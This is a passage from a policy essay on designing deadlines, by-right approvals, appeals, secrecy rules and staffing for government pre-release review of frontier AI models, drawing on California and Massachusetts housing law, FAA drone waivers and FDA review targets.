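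Nobody has measured *s*, the share of dangerous models the review catches, and the result is very sensitive to it. A 13-day review breaks even if it catches 31% of them. The direct way to estimate *s* would be to plant dangers in some models, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how many the testers find. If they found 10 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and the review would lose money at the low end of that range. The planted dangers would also have to resemble ones that nobody has thought of yet. The trial would cost a fraction of what the delays would, since at $20 million a day, CAISI's entire annual budget would cover only 12 hours of delay.

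## Whether better procedure can cure the faults of discretion

Even a board that caught most dangerous models could be slow, inconsistent and open to lobbying. Zoning boards have the same faults, and for more than fifty years American states have tried to correct them with deadlines, compulsory approvals and appeals.

### Deadlines

A shot clock is a deadline after which an undecided application counts as approved or may go to another body. California's Permit Streamlining Act has set one since 1977. A city has 30 days to tell a developer whether an application is complete. The time limit for the decision starts only once the application is complete and the state's environmental review is over.

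Officials who want more time can therefore keep finding something missing. The legislature has made this harder. According to the California Department of Housing and Community Development's *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026), when a developer resubmits an application, the city may not ask for anything it left out of its first request. The developer can appeal a finding that the application is incomplete, and if the city does not answer within 60 days, the application counts as complete. In 2024 the department still had to tell the city of Gilroy to keep its check for missing documents separate from the rest of its review.

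The act has not made approvals quick. It was in force throughout the years when Los Angeles took an average of 652 days to approve a multi-family project. *Examining Local Law, Policy, Planning Practice on Development in SF* (2024) found that San Francisco's discretionary approvals had become slower and that the city's practice was inconsistent with the act's goals.

Newer deadlines are shorter but still have gaps. Many projects need consent from other public bodies as well as the city, and these bodies had 90 days to decide. California YIMBY's *AB 1007 (B. Rubio)* (2025) argued for 45 days, and the legislature adopted that limit for many housing projects. The California Coastal Commission and its counterpart for San Francisco Bay kept their 90 days, according to Burke, Williams & Sorensen's *Public Law Update*. Under the California State Assembly's *AB 301*, a permit would count as approved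 if a state department missed its deadline, but the department could ask for any number of revisions, so an official could respond on the last day with a new list of changes.

Since 2023, builders in Texas have been able to hire a qualified outside reviewer if the local government does not respond promptly, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reforms Spur Faster Housing Approvals in California* (2024). The project still gets a review, which automatic approval does not guarantee.

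### Approvals that a city must give

California's SB 35, passed in 2017, takes the decision away from local boards in cities that have fallen behind on state housing targets. These cities must approve a block of flats by right if it meets their written planning rules, its developer pays union-level wages, and 10% or 50% of its homes are reserved for people on lower incomes. According to *Streamlining Multifamily Housing Production in California* (Manji and Finnigan, 2023), a city has 60 days to decide whether a project of up to 150 homes qualifies, and 90 days for a larger one. Any design review must end within 90 days for the smaller projects and 180 days for the larger ones.

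The law seems to have saved a lot of time. In Los Angeles, 18 projects that used it took a median of 2.7 months to get approval, compared with about seven months for 11 similar projects before the law, Pew Charitable Trusts reports. In San Francisco, nine projects took a median of about four months, while the only comparable earlier project took more than a year. The samples are small, and nearly all the projects consisted entirely of subsidised homes, which a city might have approved quickly anyway. San Francisco still took more than three years on average to approve new housing of all kinds.

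Some cities resisted state housing laws. Burbank's council appointed itself the design review board and refused a townhouse project. It approved a modified version in October 2022, after the developer sued and the state issued a notice of violation. Huntington Beach challenged several of these laws, including SB 35, and lost, according to the Bay Area Council's *Terner Center Study Affirms Value of Housing Reforms*.

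Delays also occurred in the steps that had no deadline. Before a developer can formally apply, the city must offer to consult Native American tribes about the site. Each step towards starting the consultation has a 30-day limit, but the consultation itself has none. Many cities also had no objective design standards, so they first had to work out what a project could comply with.

From 2018 to 2021, developers proposed 156 projects under SB 35, totaling more than 18,000 homes. Most were in places where officials already wanted them. Elsewhere, developers worried about losing the city's goodwill or funding. Manji and Finnigan conclude that the law works "better as a carrot than a stick". A frontier developer with a legal right to release its model might hesitate to use that right for the same reason.

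### A body above the town

Massachusetts lets local boards keep their discretion but allows a state committee to overrule them. Its Chapter 40B, a 1969 law that voters chose to keep in 2010, applies to towns where less than 10% of homes count as subsidised. If such a town refuses a subsidised project, the developer can appeal to the Housing Appeals Committee. The town must then prove that a valid local concern, such as safety or open space, outweighs the region's need for housing, whereas the baker has to prove her own case.

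Goetz and Wang's *Overriding Exclusion* reports that the committee overturned 76 of the 94 refusals it heard in the law's first 25 years. Towns responded by refusing fewer projects and negotiating more, so the committee influenced many decisions that never reached it.

The number of towns meeting the 10% goal rose from 24 of 351 in 1997 to 65 in 2017. That probably overstates the progress, because the state counts every flat in a rental building if a quarter of them are affordable, and it divides by a housing total that it updates only once a decade. Thirty-five towns had no subsidised homes in either year. Towns with larger white populations built less subsidised housing.

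An MIT study followed 369 applications in Greater Boston from 1999 to 2005. Almost 90% of the developers eventually got their permit, but only 55% had secured building permits by the time of the study, partly because neighbours had sued, according to Banker & Tradesman's *MIT Report*. The right to go to court protects applicants from a biased board, but it also let opponents stall projects that the board had approved.

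### Reasons, records and professionals

The *Massachusetts Comprehensive Permit Law* requires the state's Housing Appeals Committee to publish its findings and reasons within 30 days of the end of a hearing, which helps it treat towns alike. The state shields towns that have recently added enough subsidised housing, and Wakefield's board argued for a way of counting that would have let it use the same homes to qualify more than once. The committee rejected the argument, and Landlaw's *Massachusetts Housing Appeals Committee Reporter* (2024) published the ruling, so other towns know not to try it. Lexington's board seldom recorded its reasons, so it had no such body of rulings to follow. But a board can also meet a duty to give reasons by copying the ordinance's wording, as one in New York did, so the duty works only if judges are willing to reject empty findings.

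Published data make evasion easier to find. California's cities must report their housing applications and approvals to the state each year, which let Manji and Finnigan count the SB 35 projects. The reports are incomplete, though, and researchers could not tell whether approvals had sped up in Oakland or Los Angeles County.

Washington State lets cities and counties replace the lay board with a hearing examiner, usually a lawyer, who takes evidence much as a judge does and issues a written decision. The evidence that this improves decisions is mostly indirect. Lexington's professional planners followed the sign rules much more closely than its board did. In North Carolina, training lay members made little difference to how often boards granted variances.

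### Drone waivers that became rules

Zoning boards can hear the same request for decades without anyone changing the code. The FAA did better with small drones. Its Part 107 rules, which took effect in August 2016, required operators to fly below 400 feet, in daylight, within sight, and away from uninvolved people. An operator could get a waiver from a limit by showing that the flight would be safe.

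General Aviation News (2020) reported that by 2020 a trade association had counted 3,946 waivers, 92% of them for flying at night. So many similar requests pointed to a fault in the rule. The FAA proposed a change in February 2019 and published it in January 2021, in *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021).

| Kind of flight | Waivers granted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
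| At night | More than 4,000 from August 2016 | Since 2021, any operator may fly at night after training, with a flashing light visible for three miles |
| Over people | 175 by September 2020 | Since 2021, operators may do this in four categories, based mainly on how badly the drone could hurt someone |
| Beyond the operator's sight | More than 1,000 by December 2025 | The FAA proposed a rule in August 2025 but had not finished it by 3 December 2026 |

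The FAA used the waivers as evidence. Some commenters wanted it to require a particular colour of light, but none of the night waivers had required one, and the agency saw no need to. When others raised fears for people on the ground, the FAA answered that none of the 175 operators with waivers to fly over people had reported an injury. It cancelled the old night waivers on 17 May 2021 so that everyone had to follow the same rule.

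A clean record like this can rule out frequent accidents but not rare ones. If every waiver carried a 1.7% chance of an injury, 175 waivers would still produce no injuries about one time in 20. By the same reasoning, 20 AI releases without a catastrophe would be compatible with a 14% chance of catastrophe at each release. The FAA could tolerate some uncertainty because it also limited how hard most drones could hit a person. Nobody can set a similar limit on the damage from a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

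The FAA has found it harder to write a rule for flights beyond the operator's sight. In 2024 it granted 203 waivers for such flights and approved an estimated 19% of waiver applications of all kinds, according to *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, an Inside Unmanned Systems article by the head of the same trade association. In *Drones* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that more than half of the 15 industry groups it interviewed said the FAA had not clearly explained its requirements. Some had received conflicting answers from different offices. As of March 2026, the FAA still did not analyse its waiver reviews for lessons.

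Congress also required the FAA to propose its Part 108 rule by September 2024 and finish it within 16 months of the proposal. The FAA published the proposal 11 months late. The final rule was due on 7 December 2026, but on 3 December it was still in a White House review that had begun in July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Missing the deadline has no automatic consequence.

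One reason for the difficulty is that the rule would also change the duties of other pilots, whereas a waiver can only set conditions for one drone operator. Under the proposal, a small plane that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone.

Requests for exceptions can also stall before regulators decide on them. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends that agencies use waivers and pilot programmes for AI while they gather evidence, but it also describes a case of such delay. General Motors applied in January 2018 for exemptions for a self-driving car. Officials took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its application in 2020 without having received a decision.

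### A mixed design for AI

A legislature could build these remedies into an AI law. Developers could release most models by right, and officials would review only those above a published threshold. The deadlines in the table are illustrative.

| Release | Deadline for officials | If they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 3 working days to check that the test results are complete | The developer may release the model |
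| Above the threshold, hosted by the developer | 21 days | The developer may release it, and officials can still order it off the market |
| Above the threshold, open weights | 21 days | A panel of judges has 14 more days to decide |
| Exception to a ban | 45 days | The ban stands, and the applicant may go to court |

The threshold for review could be based on what publicly available models can already do. OpenAI's Terra might have been released without review, since it performed about as well as a model already on sale. Officials would also need a fixed upper limit, or developers could reach a dangerous ability through a series of small steps that each escaped review.

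The deadline would have to cover every compulsory step, including any period when only trusted partners have the model. California's experience suggests that delay will otherwise move to whichever step has no time limit. Officials could ask once for missing documents from a published list, and could extend the deadline once if a test revealed something unexpected.

Open weights have a different default because, if release were automatic, an overworked agency could allow a permanent mistake by doing nothing. If refusal were automatic, it could ban open models the same way, so in the table these cases go to judges.

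Deadlines can make reviewers less careful. The FDA has had target dates for drug reviews since 1992. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before those dates later had more safety problems than other drugs, although the FDA disputed their data. Officials about to miss a deadline might also refuse a model as a precaution. The law could discourage this by making the agency justify each refusal in writing and prove its case to a judge, as Massachusetts towns must before the state committee. Congress would have to write these requirements into the law, since most export-control decisions are exempt from ordinary judicial review.

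The law would also have to limit court challenges by opponents. A rival or an advocacy group could challenge the approval of a hosted model, but the model would stay on sale during the case. For open weights, a challenge would be useful only before release, so the court would need a short deadline of its own.

Exceptions would expire after a year, like Utah's waivers. Once the agency had granted ten of the same kind, it would have to propose a general rule within six months or explain publicly why it would not. If it did neither, anyone who met the same conditions could use the exception. The agency would therefore face a penalty for lateness, which the FAA does not. This approach would suit minor exceptions, such as a changed reporting format. It would be reckless for a model without its biology filter, since ten uses without an accident provide very little evidence about the risk of an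 epidemic.

### When the reasons are secret

The FAA posts its drone waivers online, in *Part 107 Waivers Issued*, where a rival operator can look up who received one and for what. Some parts of a mixed design would not work if officials kept it as secret as the White House's AI framework and hacking benchmark.

Release by right depends on developers knowing where the threshold is. Officials could publish the kinds of test, sample questions and the pass mark while keeping the real questions secret, as examiners do. This would give attackers little help. A secret pass mark would turn the system back into discretionary approval, because every developer near the frontier would have to ask officials whether it could release its model.

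A requirement to give written reasons could partly survive the need for secrecy. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Congress could give AI developers the same right. Federal judges can read classified evidence without a security clearance, so a court could check that evidence too. But the developer's lawyers might not see it, and a judge who hears only the government's account of a jailbreak may miss what the developer's engineers would have noticed.

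Secrecy would weaken precedent most, because a developer cannot cite decisions it has never seen. Publishing the reasons a year later would help, since by then other models would probably have matched the one reviewed and the details would be less dangerous. Officials could immediately publish the number of applications and refusals and how many days decisions took. GAO's auditors, who can work with classified files, could compare the decisions and report whether similar cases had similar outcomes, but their findings would come too late to help a company that had already lost its lead.

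Secrecy would also slow the change from exceptions to rules, because people outside the government could not correct a rule they were not allowed to read. The FAA received more than 900 public comments on its proposal for drone flights at night and over people, and added a fourth category because of them.

### Too few reviewers

Deadlines only work if the agency has enough staff to meet them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a review takes ten specialists three weeks and that each specialist costs $400,000 a year, including computing. Thirty reviews a year would take 900 specialist-weeks, or 20 people working 45 weeks each. They would cost $8 million, most of CAISI's $10 million budget.

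If allowing some releases by right cut reviews to six a year, the work would occupy four people on average. But three developers might apply in the same week, and the agency would then need 30 specialists at once. Keeping 30 on staff would cost $12 million a year. A threshold reduces the total work much more than the peak, and the agency must staff for the peak to meet its deadlines.

Experience may speed up reviews. The FAA's average time to certify a drone delivery company fell from 2.5 years to six to eight months, according to DRONELIFE (2025), although the agency had certified only six companies. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) includes plans for a specialist inspector workforce and describes using AI to process waivers faster. An agency regulating AI could also use models for paperwork, but a developer would have good reason to object if a competitor's model helped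 to judge its model.

Outside reviewers could handle the applications the agency is too busy to review, as they do for Texas builders. But Texas has many qualified building inspectors, while few people can test a frontier model, and many of them work for the companies under review. The agency would probably have to borrow specialists from the national laboratories and intelligence agencies, and pay enough to keep its own.

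The FDA's target dates were introduced along with fees that drug companies pay and the agency uses to hire reviewers. A similar fee of $400,000 on each of 30 releases could pay for 30 specialists, and it would be small compared with the cost of a frontier model. The fee would make the agency depend on the industry for its budget. But a fee fixed by statute is safer than the computing power that Anthropic promised the government, because a developer could not withdraw the fee after a quarrel.
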